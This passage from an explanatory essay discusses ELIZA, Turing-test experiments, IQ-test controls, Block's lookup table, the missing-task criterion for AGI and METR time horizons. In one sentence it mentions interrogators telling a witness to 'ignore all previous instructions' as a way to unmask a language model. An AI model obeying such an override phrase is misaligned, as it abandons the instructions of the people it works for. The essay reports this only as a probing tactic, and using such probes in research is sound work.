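3. **Reassembly rule.** The program takes the phrase "do you often think of" and adds the fourth part. It prints "Do you often think of your first boat".

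When "remember" next appears, the program uses another reassembly rule, such as "Does thinking of … bring anything else to mind". If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user mentioned earlier. None of these rules depends on the word "boats", so a user who typed "I remember glub florp" would get "Do you often think of glub florp".

People nevertheless responded to ELIZA as if it understood them. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after she had exchanged a few messages with it. The tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities became known as the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum objected when people treated ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test, and *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he had not intended it as a chatbot.

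Cruder programs have had the same effect. Humphrys (2008), in *How my program passed the Turing Test*, describes an ELIZA-like program he put on the internet in 1989. He attributes its success to profanity and relentless aggression, and says that whether it passed depends on how one defines the rules. Aggression probably helped because people in a furious argument often ignore what the other person just said, as does a program that can't follow a conversation.

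### A controlled test with ELIZA in it

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists, circulated the results of a three-party test in 2025 and published them with a longer follow-up in 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people online. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which typically had eight messages each.

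Some language models received a minimal instruction that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA ran on a version of the DOCTOR script. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
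|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal instruction | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instruction | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, minimal instruction | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met the usual standard for passing, since interrogators did no better than chance at picking the person. But interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the person 73 per cent of the time, and *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that a machine should never outperform humans on such a test, so its best possible score is 50 per cent. The objection has some merit, because an interrogator who knew about this result could have identified the person 73 per cent of the time by picking whichever witness seemed less human. The model was therefore not strictly indistinguishable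 from people.

Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too, and that some humans would beat others more than half the time. They suggest that an interrogator compares each witness with a mental picture of how humans and machines behave, and that GPT-4.5 fitted the picture of a human better than many humans did. They wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

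To test longer conversations, Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games in which 205 new online participants had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. ELIZA's score was about ten percentage points lower than it had been with online participants in the five-minute games, and LLaMa's was about nine points lower. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, but a conversation of an hour or two might still expose the language models as well.

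In May 2026 Segersven and Henttonen ran an independent test in Finnish, with no time limit, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 correctly picked the human, 16 picked ChatGPT 5.2, and 3 were too unsure to count either way. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that Finnish judges would recognise the machine, because the internet contains much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. The model was helped by instructions to match the length of the human's answer.

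The test counted as a pass if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, a rule that makes it easier to pass in a small study. With only 36 games, it is hard to show that judges are doing better than guessing, even when they are. If Finnish judges could pick the human two-thirds of the time, a rough calculation suggests that a study of this size would still report a pass almost half the time. The Finnish study also had no program like ELIZA to show that its judges could recognise a weak machine. It adds some support to the result from San Diego, but probably less than the length of the games suggests.

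Barnett's version requires judges with expertise in AI. Neither experiment chose its judges this way, and there are signs that experts might do better. In San Diego, the few interrogators who typed nonsense or tried known tricks, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate. In Finland, a third of the judgements rested mainly on language, often on the belief that colloquial Finnish must come from a person, and these judgements were wrong more often than right. Judges who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better. But Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who knew about language models or frequently used chatbots were not reliably more accurate.

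### Whether ELIZA discredits the test

ELIZA fails the standard Turing test. It lost 77 per cent of its five-minute games and 83 per cent of the longer ones. Critics have long argued that ELIZA passes the test without being intelligent, so a pass can't show that a system is intelligent. Hardly anyone disputes that ELIZA lacks intelligence, but the argument works against loose versions of the test, in which fooling some people some of the time counts as a pass, and not against the standard one.

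Researchers have to run a simple program through each version of the Turing test to find out which versions it can pass. This check is the trivial-program control, and ELIZA served as the control in San Diego. Without it, a language model's score of 50 per cent could have meant only that the interrogators weren't paying attention.

In 23 per cent of games, interrogators judged ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to be the human instead of the living person. If every mistake came from guessing, they must have guessed in 46 per cent of games, since a guess is right half the time, and that would be a lot of inattention. But some who picked ELIZA gave reasons. One wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another thought the witness was being sarcastic. They expected an AI to be polite and helpful, so ELIZA's evasions seemed human. Some of the 23 per cent therefore reflects what people now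 believe about machines, and the same program might have scored differently before people had used ChatGPT.

GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which is more damaging to the test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o could translate between languages, write working code and explain a contract, none of which ELIZA could do. A measure of intelligence that scores the two equally fails over at least that part of its range. GPT-4.5's score also doubled when it was given a persona, which added nothing to its ability to reason. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

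Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and the conversations support this. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Those who decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something tended to be right, so a machine does better if it hides what it knows. A system that could do every office job would lose if it openly showed its abilities, so failing the Turing test is very weak evidence that a system isn't AGI.

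It is harder to say how much a pass shows. Jones and Bergen argue that slang and typing errors can't fully explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it in half of its games. That seems right for a machine like ELIZA, which would lose track of the conversation however much slang it used. But once both witnesses can hold a conversation, style may well decide which one the judge picks, as it often did in Finland. A pass in a short game shows that a system can converse about everyday life at roughly a human standard. No earlier machine had done this under controlled conditions, but it is a small part of what people mean by general intelligence.

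If ELIZA, the control, fails a test, this shows only that the test can detect something ELIZA lacks, which may be no more than the ability to stay on the subject. A better program could have that ability and still not be intelligent.

### The same control for IQ tests

IQ tests failed a control of this kind in 2003. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a Perl program of about 960 lines that began as an undergraduate project. The program searched each question for keywords, much as ELIZA did, to identify the type of question, then applied a fixed method for that type. Given a series of numbers, it checked whether they rose by a constant amount, multiplied by a constant factor, or followed another common pattern. Asked for two letters that would complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", it tried endings from a word list until one fitted all three.

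The program averaged 96 on twelve tests, where the human average is about 100. It scored above 100 on eight of them and reached 112.5 on one. On tests that relied more on language and general knowledge, it scored as low as 59.

These scores slightly overstate the program's ability. A person had to retype most of the questions in a form it could handle. It also had no method for several common types of question, including picture puzzles and finding the odd one out, and for those Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for random guessing. But the retyping mostly changed the layout and didn't supply answers, and human candidates guess too. The control still shows that a machine can reach an average score by being good at a few kinds of puzzle.

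In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed IQ tests as a challenge for computers and doubted that anyone would take it up soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that somebody had already done so eight years earlier.

Sanghi and Dowe think the Turing test is harder than an IQ test because the interrogator can respond to the answers. The questions on an IQ test are fixed in advance, so a programmer can study old tests and prepare for each type of question. An interrogator who suspects a prepared answer can ask a follow-up question that the programmer didn't foresee. This makes the test harder only if interrogators ask such questions, and most of those in San Diego preferred to chat.

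### Are language models a larger ELIZA?

Gary Marcus uses ELIZA to criticize language models rather than the Turing test. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he called them "deeply flawed imitators that are preying on the Eliza effect". He seems to be arguing that people mistake fluent text for understanding, and that language models produce fluent text by imitating their training data, so the impression that they understand is no evidence that they do.

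The ELIZA effect is real, which supports the premise about people, but the premise about language models is more doubtful if it means that they work as ELIZA did. ELIZA could print "boat" only because the user had typed it. A language model can explain why a boat floats and what would sink it, and it can point out the problem if the user claims that the boat is made of salt. It learned to do this from text, and whether that amounts to understanding is debatable, but it isn't rearranging the user's words.

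Marcus also has evidence that doesn't depend on the comparison. He describes systems that mislabelled the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when asked for three, and produced wiring diagrams that could kill someone who trusted them. He says such systems often go wrong when a task differs from their training data. These are real failures, but examples from 2025 can't show what later systems get wrong, and a system that makes some absurd mistakes may still be competent at many other things.

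If Marcus is right about fluency, the remedy is to judge systems by results that fluent writing can't improve. Computer code either runs or doesn't, and good writing can't help a proof pass a computer's line-by-line check. ELIZA would fail these tasks, while current language models often succeed. The ELIZA effect is therefore a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation, but not a result that someone has checked independently.

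### ELIZA as the starting point for generality

Some people who think AGI has already arrived cite ELIZA to argue that current language models are plainly general by comparison. They say critics compare these models with an ideal human who never makes a silly mistake, and that it would be fairer to compare them with earlier machines. One participant in the debate over GPT-4 illustrated this view by asking for a system that can play chess, talk about playing chess, get bored with chess and change the subject.

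The argument needs a premise about what "general" means. If it means only "not narrow", the conclusion follows easily. But if it means roughly the breadth and competence of a person, then doing better than ELIZA proves very little, because a system could do much better than ELIZA and still fall short of that standard.

ELIZA is also a peculiar baseline because, in one respect, it was already as general as a program can be. It could respond to a remark on any subject because it ignored the subject. The argument therefore has to count only the topics on which a system is competent. But ELIZA wasn't competent at anything, so people need a human standard again to judge how competent a system is. Clerk, the imaginary office system, is vastly more general than ELIZA, but that doesn't settle whether it is AGI.

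The comparison with ELIZA is a useful reminder of how little earlier programs could do, which people forget when they call a current model "just autocomplete" because it miscounted some hands. Marcus could accept this without giving up his own argument, because a system can be far more capable than any earlier machine and still seem more capable than it is.

### Block's lookup table

All of these arguments concern real programs. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to show that no test of behaviour could define intelligence, however good the judges were. He first dealt with gullible judges by asking whether a machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it, rather than whether it can fool someone. He then designed a machine that could do this but was obviously not intelligent.

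To build the machine, programmers choose a length for the conversation, say one hour. They list everything a person might type first, with a sensible reply to each. For each of those exchanges, they list everything the person might type next, with another reply, and continue until they have covered the hour. The machine only has to look up the conversation so far in this enormous table and print the reply stored next to it. It would converse as well as the programmers do, but it would do no more thinking than a jukebox. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

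The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Suppose the interrogator has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. For a conversation of *n* turns, the table must hold a reply to each of 1,000ⁿ possible sequences. Ten turns require 10³⁰ replies, and 27 turns require 10⁸¹, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that can hold such a conversation must produce its replies by a method that needs less storage.

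Block knew that the table was impossible in practice, but he thought this didn't matter. If "intelligent" meant "able to give sensible replies", then even an imaginary machine with that ability would be intelligent, and this one isn't. This seems right as a point about the meaning of the word, although a behaviourist can insist that the table would be intelligent. But the table's impossibility matters a great deal to anyone who treats the test as evidence of intelligence. If the only unintelligent machines that could pass a demanding test are too large for the universe, a real machine that passes is probably intelligent. A more realistic worry is that smaller unintelligent machines could pass by using other tricks, and Block's example doesn't show how well those tricks could work.

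One could also object that the intelligence belongs to the programmers. They had to think of every sensible reply, and the machine merely plays their answers back, as a recording plays back a pianist. Block could agree, since this is a reason to deny that the machine itself is intelligent. But the objection does suggest that a sensible conversation is evidence of intelligence somewhere, and that examiners then have to find out whether it is in the machine. They can ask about events that happened after the programmers finished their work, or keep talking past the hour the programmers prepared for.

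Sanghi and Dowe describe a more direct solution, which Dowe and a colleague had proposed in the 1990s. A machine should have to pass the Turing test and also contain a compressed representation of the subjects it talks about. They reasoned that learning involves finding a short rule behind many cases, as Newton did with gravity. Block's table fails this requirement because it stores every case separately. ELIZA's script is very short, but ELIZA can't hold the conversation. The drawback is that examiners can no longer judge by behaviour alone and have to look inside the machine, as Block said they would need to.

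Language models aren't lookup tables of Block's kind. The version of LLaMa in the San Diego experiment consists of about 405 billion numbers, while a table for just ten turns of conversation would need more than a billion billion times that many replies. That doesn't prove that the model understands anything, since a system can combine memorised fragments without storing whole conversations. Segersven and Henttonen argue that people who dismiss a passed test as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. This doesn't answer Block, whose machine converses perfectly by definition, but it is a better answer to people who dismiss real systems. However, the Finnish judges who took colloquial language as proof that they were talking to a human show that part of that competence can be quite superficial.

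## Finding a task that people can do and the system cannot

An interrogator who only makes small talk may never discover what a machine can't do. A critic can instead look directly for a task that people can do and the machine can't. Under the missing-task criterion, a system is AGI once nobody can find an information task that people can do and it cannot. An information task is one whose inputs and outputs are both information, such as translating a letter or finding the mistake in a spreadsheet, so a system doesn't need a body to qualify.

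Like the Turing test, the rule doesn't require people to define intelligence or list its parts. The critic proposes a task, a person and the machine each try it, and both sides look at the results. The ARC puzzles are an organised search for tasks of this kind. But the rule leaves several details open, so two examiners can watch the same performance and disagree about whether the system passes.

### What the rule leaves open

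Read literally, the rule says:

For every information task *t*, if some person can do *t*, then the system can do *t*.

If the test allows any task that some person can do, that person can be different each time, so the system has to match a Finnish tax lawyer on Finnish tax and a crossword champion on crosswords. An easier test would include only tasks that most adults can do. A system that knows nothing about Finnish tax could pass it, but would still have to do what nearly everyone does without effort, such as remembering what a colleague asked for yesterday.

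The result also depends on how much practice the examiner allows. The card game that Clerk, the imaginary office system, learns so slowly is an information task, because people can play it on a screen. If the examiner allows only as much practice as a child needs, the critic has found a missing task and Clerk isn't AGI. With unlimited practice, Clerk learns the game and the critic has to find another task.

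Whether a system can do a task can depend on the instructions and tools the examiner allows. The essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes a test in which several models from early 2025 had to solve a sliding puzzle, with six tiles and three empty squares, in the fewest moves. Claude 3.7 made illegal moves and lost track of tiles. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, though an online solver needed only 15. But when Claude was first asked how to solve such puzzles in general and then given the same puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution.

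Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes these choices into the definition. Whether a system counts as AGI depends on a family of tasks, a distribution μ that gives the chance of drawing each task, a performance measure Π, and a budget *B* of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. One requirement that Majumdar's notation can express is

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn from μ

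System *A* must score at least θ on all but a share δ of the tasks, within its budget. Setting δ to zero gives the literal rule, except for tasks that have no chance of being drawn. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI that leaves out these choices is undefined rather than false. That may be too strict for ordinary speech. People understand "Ana speaks good French" without a task distribution because they share a rough idea of everyday French, though they have much less of a shared idea of "any task a human can do".

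### Three versions of the claim

Claims of this kind vary widely in their details. The strict version applies the rule literally. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the leading language models could perform competently at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", but they limited this to tasks that people can pose and answer in natural language, with quantifiable results. The argument that GPT-4 was already AGI relies on another version, that the model does at least as well as a random person on most text tasks.

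| Version | Human comparator | Tasks | Exceptions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Not specified, but the system must be competent | Information tasks in natural language, with quantifiable results | A few |
| Text-task claim about GPT-4 | A random person who speaks the language | Tasks that people can describe and complete in text | Anything short of half |
| Strict version | Anyone who can do the task | All information tasks | None |

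The limit to quantifiable results excludes more than it seems to. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If performance is quantifiable only when a computer can check it, the claim doesn't cover these tasks, where models seem weakest. If expert ratings are enough, both tasks are exceptions to the claim. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could defend the limit as keeping the claim testable, but they would need to say which kind of measurement they mean.

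Doing better than a random person is very easy on specialised tasks and quite hard on ordinary ones. A random person asked to draft a will under Scottish law would produce almost nothing useful, so even a mediocre draft would be better. But nearly any adult can learn within a few games not to lose at tic-tac-toe, so a model has to play almost perfectly to match them. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures* describes OpenAI's o1 losing repeatedly to the same strategy in a single chat. A system could therefore beat a random person at most text tasks, because so many of them are specialised, and still fail at a good number that everyone can do. Some people defend GPT-4 by pointing out that most humans can't write a series of novels, but they can't defend failures at tic-tac-toe in the same way.

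Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wouldn't regard a few failures as a refutation, because they think of general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions, including the range of topics, tasks and languages a model can handle. Their best evidence is that a model can take on a task nobody trained it for, given a description or a few examples. For instance, they suggest asking for "equiantonyms", which they define as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A narrow system can't take on new tasks this way, however many its engineers have given it, so the evidence does separate language models from Deep Blue. But the headline claim that AGI is "already here" is a yes-or-no verdict, which a scorecard can't support without a threshold.

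### Why no single person could pass the strict version

Suppose three people can each do 60 per cent of the tasks on a long list, and their abilities are independent, so whether one can do a task doesn't depend on whether the others can. The chance that none of them can do a given task is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, so together they cover about 94 per cent of the list.

Now suppose a system can do 70 per cent of the tasks, again independently. It can do more than any of the three people, but it fails at 30 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them can do. These failures make up 0.3 × 0.936, or about 28 per cent, of the whole list, so a critic who picks tasks at random will usually find one within the first few tries.

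Each of the three people does worse by the same standard. Each is unable to do 40 per cent of the tasks, and 84 per cent of those can be done by at least one of the other two, so each person falls short on about 34 per cent of the list. Adding more people makes the standard harder. Ten people with these abilities would together cover 99.99 per cent of the tasks, so the system would have to do practically everything. The strict version compares one system with a whole population, and a system that passed it would have a wider range of abilities than any person has ever had.

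Assuming independence exaggerates the gap, because human abilities overlap. Nearly everyone can do the easy tasks, and people who can do the hard ones can usually do the easy ones too. In the extreme case, all three people can do the same 60 per cent. If those tasks were also the easiest for the system, its 70 per cent would include all of them, and the critic would find no task that the people can do and the system cannot.

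A critic's chances of finding such a task depend less on how many tasks the system can do than on whether the same tasks are hard for it and for people. METR describes AI abilities as "jagged" compared with human ones, meaning a model may do well at something most people find difficult and badly at something they find easy. This explains why critics have been able to find tasks that systems can't do, even when those systems have far more knowledge than the critics.

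### The argument from individual people

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent. His co-authors were Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests there). Erika Johnson's article for the university quotes Chen's conclusion that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

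No person can do every cognitive task, yet individuals count as generally intelligent, so Chen and his colleagues think it unfair to ask more of a machine. They assess the evidence in three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, expert tier requires results such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They say the best models have reached the first two tiers.

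They are right that the strict version is too demanding for a system that only has to be as general as a person. But that doesn't show that current models are that general. Suppose the system's 70 per cent includes olympiad mathematics and Scottish wills, but not remembering what someone said yesterday or learning a card game in an afternoon. Each person's 60 per cent would almost certainly include those last two. People differ enormously in their expertise, but they share a large core of ordinary abilities, and a model can match experts without having all of that core. A fairer rule might allow the system to lack any specialised skill, as a person can, but require it to do the things that nearly everyone can do.

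In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a collection of replies from philosophers and other readers, Daniel Story objects that Chen and his colleagues shift their definition of AGI. They first describe it as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and later dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric. Story replies that a definition based on human tasks is already anthropocentric, and that some of those tasks involve controlling a body. The missing-task criterion at least excludes bodily tasks openly, since it is explicitly limited to information. But anyone who uses it still needs a better reason for that limit than that the system would otherwise fail.

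Will Conner objects that a generally intelligent system may need to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Chen and his colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals, and compare them with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner thinks this reply is far too quick. The missing-task criterion could make his objection testable, because deciding what to do next is often an information task. An examiner could give a scientist and a model the same laboratory results and ask each what to study next. If the lack of independent goals matters, the model's proposals should be worse. If they are just as good, it is harder to say what the model is missing.

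Tim Maudlin's objection applies to every version of the criterion. He repeats Ned Block's argument about the look-up table and adds that when a person gives a good answer, we also know that she has a human brain, which rightly affects what we infer. He compares this to judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not if many people have spent years making imitation fruit and you may be looking at their work.

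Knowing how a system works is relevant to whether it thinks, but not to whether it can translate a contract. When another reader asks whether any level of performance alone could convince him, Maudlin says no, so for him the missing-task criterion could never be sufficient. He goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good output needn't be larger than the visible universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

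Elisa Freschi thinks the paper fails to explain why models need so much more data than children. The paper argues that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. That seems right about chess, which both masters already know. But the missing-task criterion also allows tasks such as playing a new game this afternoon, and the argument doesn't cover those.

Kenny Easwaran questions whether humans have general intelligence at all. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, one that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. Chen's conclusion is conditional ("insofar as"), so if people aren't fully general, the argument shows only that models share whatever people have. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related point that Chen's argument shifts from "general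 intelligence" to "AGI", and a reader who accepts the first in an everyday sense may not accept everything that people now mean by the second.

### Marcus's counterexamples

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), which listed tasks that the models of the time couldn't do competently. The models couldn't multiply five-digit numbers, reliably follow the rules of chess, write a biography without making things up, read and understand a whole book, or cross-examine a hostile witness. Marcus and Davis added that one of them had a nine-year-old child who was better at the multiplication.

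These are good counterexamples to a claim about "pretty much any" task, particularly because several are so ordinary. But the list mixes tasks most adults can do, such as multiplying five-digit numbers on paper, with tasks very few can do, such as cross-examining a hostile witness. Failing at cross-examination counts against a system only if the examiner compares it with lawyers. Someone who claimed only that GPT-4 matched a random person could dismiss that failure, but would still have to explain the failure at multiplication.

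By 2026, some of these examples had probably weakened more than others. Multiplication is no longer a counterexample for any model that is allowed to run programs, since one line of code can do it. Illegal chess moves also disappear if the harness, the software around the model, checks each move against the rules. Whether a model can multiply or play legal chess without such help is a separate question, and how much it matters depends on whether the people it is compared with may use paper.

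The biographies are harder to dismiss. Chen and his colleagues, who defend the models, wrote in 2026 that hallucination, the invention of facts, was "becoming less prevalent", which implies that it still happens. They add that people also misremember things and say them with confidence. That is true, but a careful biographer checks her sources and can usually say which parts she is unsure of. The question for 2026 models is therefore how often they invent something compared with a competent writer who has the same time and library. We also won't know whether people can still do better with the whole books and the hostile witness until someone tests current models and suitable people on the same books and witnesses.

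Marcus and Davis also argue that if language models were AGI, everybody would use them for everything, whereas engineers still preferred other methods for robotics, planning and games. The same argument would imply that people aren't generally intelligent, since they use calculators for sums and satellites for navigation. They do so because a specialised tool is often cheaper and more accurate. The engineers' preference shows that the models weren't the best at those tasks, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hadn't claimed that they were.

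### How much a failed search can prove

A single task that people can do and the system can't is enough to refute the strict version, but no number of successes can prove it, because the system might fail the next one. This is true of any claim with "every" in it, though critics of the criterion regard it as a serious defect. People accept many such claims after a thorough search, such as the claim that there are no wolves on a small island, but they need to know how thorough the search was.

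Examiners can use random sampling to put an upper limit on the system's failure rate. Suppose they draw 300 tasks at random from a list and the system fails none of them. If it failed 1 per cent of the tasks on the list, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This result therefore still allows a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. When there are no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks sampled, so lowering it to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

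If a system fails one per cent of a list of a million tasks, there are 10,000 tasks it cannot do. A critic who knows where the system is weak may find one of these in an afternoon, even if examiners found none in 300 random draws. The one per cent figure also applies only to the list that the examiners sampled, so a sample of office tasks is little evidence of how well the system plays card games.

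Majumdar argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can take away a system's claim to AGI, because its failures may be concentrated among tasks that were rare before. This can happen to a system that only just qualifies. But shifting 2 per cent of the probability from some tasks to others can raise the failure rate by at most two percentage points, so a system that fails 1 per cent of tasks would still qualify under a rule that allows 5 per cent. Only the strict version, which allows no failures, is as fragile as Majumdar suggests.

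Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, to show that no procedure can certify AGI correctly for every possible system. Examiners can still become confident about one system by testing it, just as programmers often know that their own program will finish, although no general method can determine this for all programs.

A limited search would turn the criterion into a usable test. The organisers could recruit 200 people from different occupations, give them a month with the system, and pay a prize for each task they find. A task would count if at least eight of ten ordinary adults succeeded at it and the system succeeded in no more than two of ten attempts, with the same instructions and tools. The organisers would announce in advance how many such tasks the system could have and still pass. These numbers are only illustrative, and the organisers would have to justify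 the ones they chose. They would then report the size of the search and how many tasks it found, which both sides could accept as fact while they argued about whether the search was large enough.

### When an odd failure matters

A determined searcher can find an odd failure in almost anyone or any system. The same test applied to people could include multiplying two twenty-digit numbers mentally, or reading a thousand pages in a minute and listing every name. Majumdar mentions large-scale arithmetic as a task at which people routinely fail and machines don't. We don't conclude from such failures that people lack general intelligence, so it would be inconsistent to conclude this about a machine from a single strange failure.

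It also matters why the system failed. Language models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard for them to count the r's in "strawberry". The difficulty comes from their input rather than their reasoning, as when a colour-blind person struggles to read a number made of red and green dots.

Other small failures may be examples of a broader weakness. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures* describes a story that its author was writing with Claude, in which a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket. Later in the scene, Claude had her touch the object in her pocket as if she were still wearing the jacket. This mistake is unimportant in itself, but people have to keep track of where things are and who knows what in accounting, nursing notes and criminal investigations, so a system that was generally weak at this would fail at many important tasks.

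The searcher can check whether a failure is a quirk or a real gap by trying related tasks. If the system forgets the jacket but correctly tracks a parcel through three warehouses and a patient through four wards, the jacket was probably a quirk. If it loses the parcel and the patient as well, she has found a real gap. The essay argues that the models' failures show a general inability to deal with novelty, because the models had succeeded at so many harder things. Surprising failures make that suspicion reasonable, but a count of how often the models failed on closely related puzzles would have made it stronger, since a collection of memorable failures doesn't show how common they are.

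### How often the system must succeed

A system may succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next, but so far "can do" has been used in the same sense for people and machines. The best evidence about how much this matters comes from METR's time horizons, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model and works out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model itself usually takes much less time.

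A stricter demand for reliability reduces the figure dramatically. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated that model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes for 80 per cent. METR fits a curve that, in its usual form, is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β is how steeply success falls off. The two figures for Opus 4.5 give a β of about 0.58. If the curve held all the way down, the model would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds.

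The seven-second figure is only a rough calculation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the calculation does show that what a system "can" do depends heavily on the success rate required. A critic who demands near-certain success from Opus 4.5 would find tasks it cannot do almost everywhere, while one who accepts a 50 per cent success rate would have to look at tasks that take people most of a day.

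An average of 50 per cent can also combine tasks that the model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR, which normally runs each task six times, found that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed are the relevant ones for the missing-task criterion, because skilled people could do them and the model apparently couldn't.

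The horizons have since grown so long that METR struggles to measure them. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January and corrected a mistake in its method in March. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts that model's 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours.

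In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes the Astra figure from a report in The Information and doesn't give the success rate, so it is best to treat the figure as provisional.

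METR warns against reading a long horizon as general competence. Its standard tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it chose tasks with clear instructions that a computer can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in those areas showed similar growth but differed in absolute length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a horizon of a week in programming might therefore have a horizon of minutes in another area, and a critic would naturally look there for tasks it fails.

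Critics of the measure make some of the same points more sharply. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, emphasises that none of the tasks involve dealing with other agents and few penalise mistakes. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks, one of which is to write payment-processing code that takes experts nearly 24 hours. But he thinks it odd to rate a task's difficulty by how long people need. He has a point, since a long multiplication takes a person several minutes and a computer almost no time. METR's figures are still informative about programming, where tasks that take people longer are also harder for the models, but they can't serve as a general scale of difficulty for machines.

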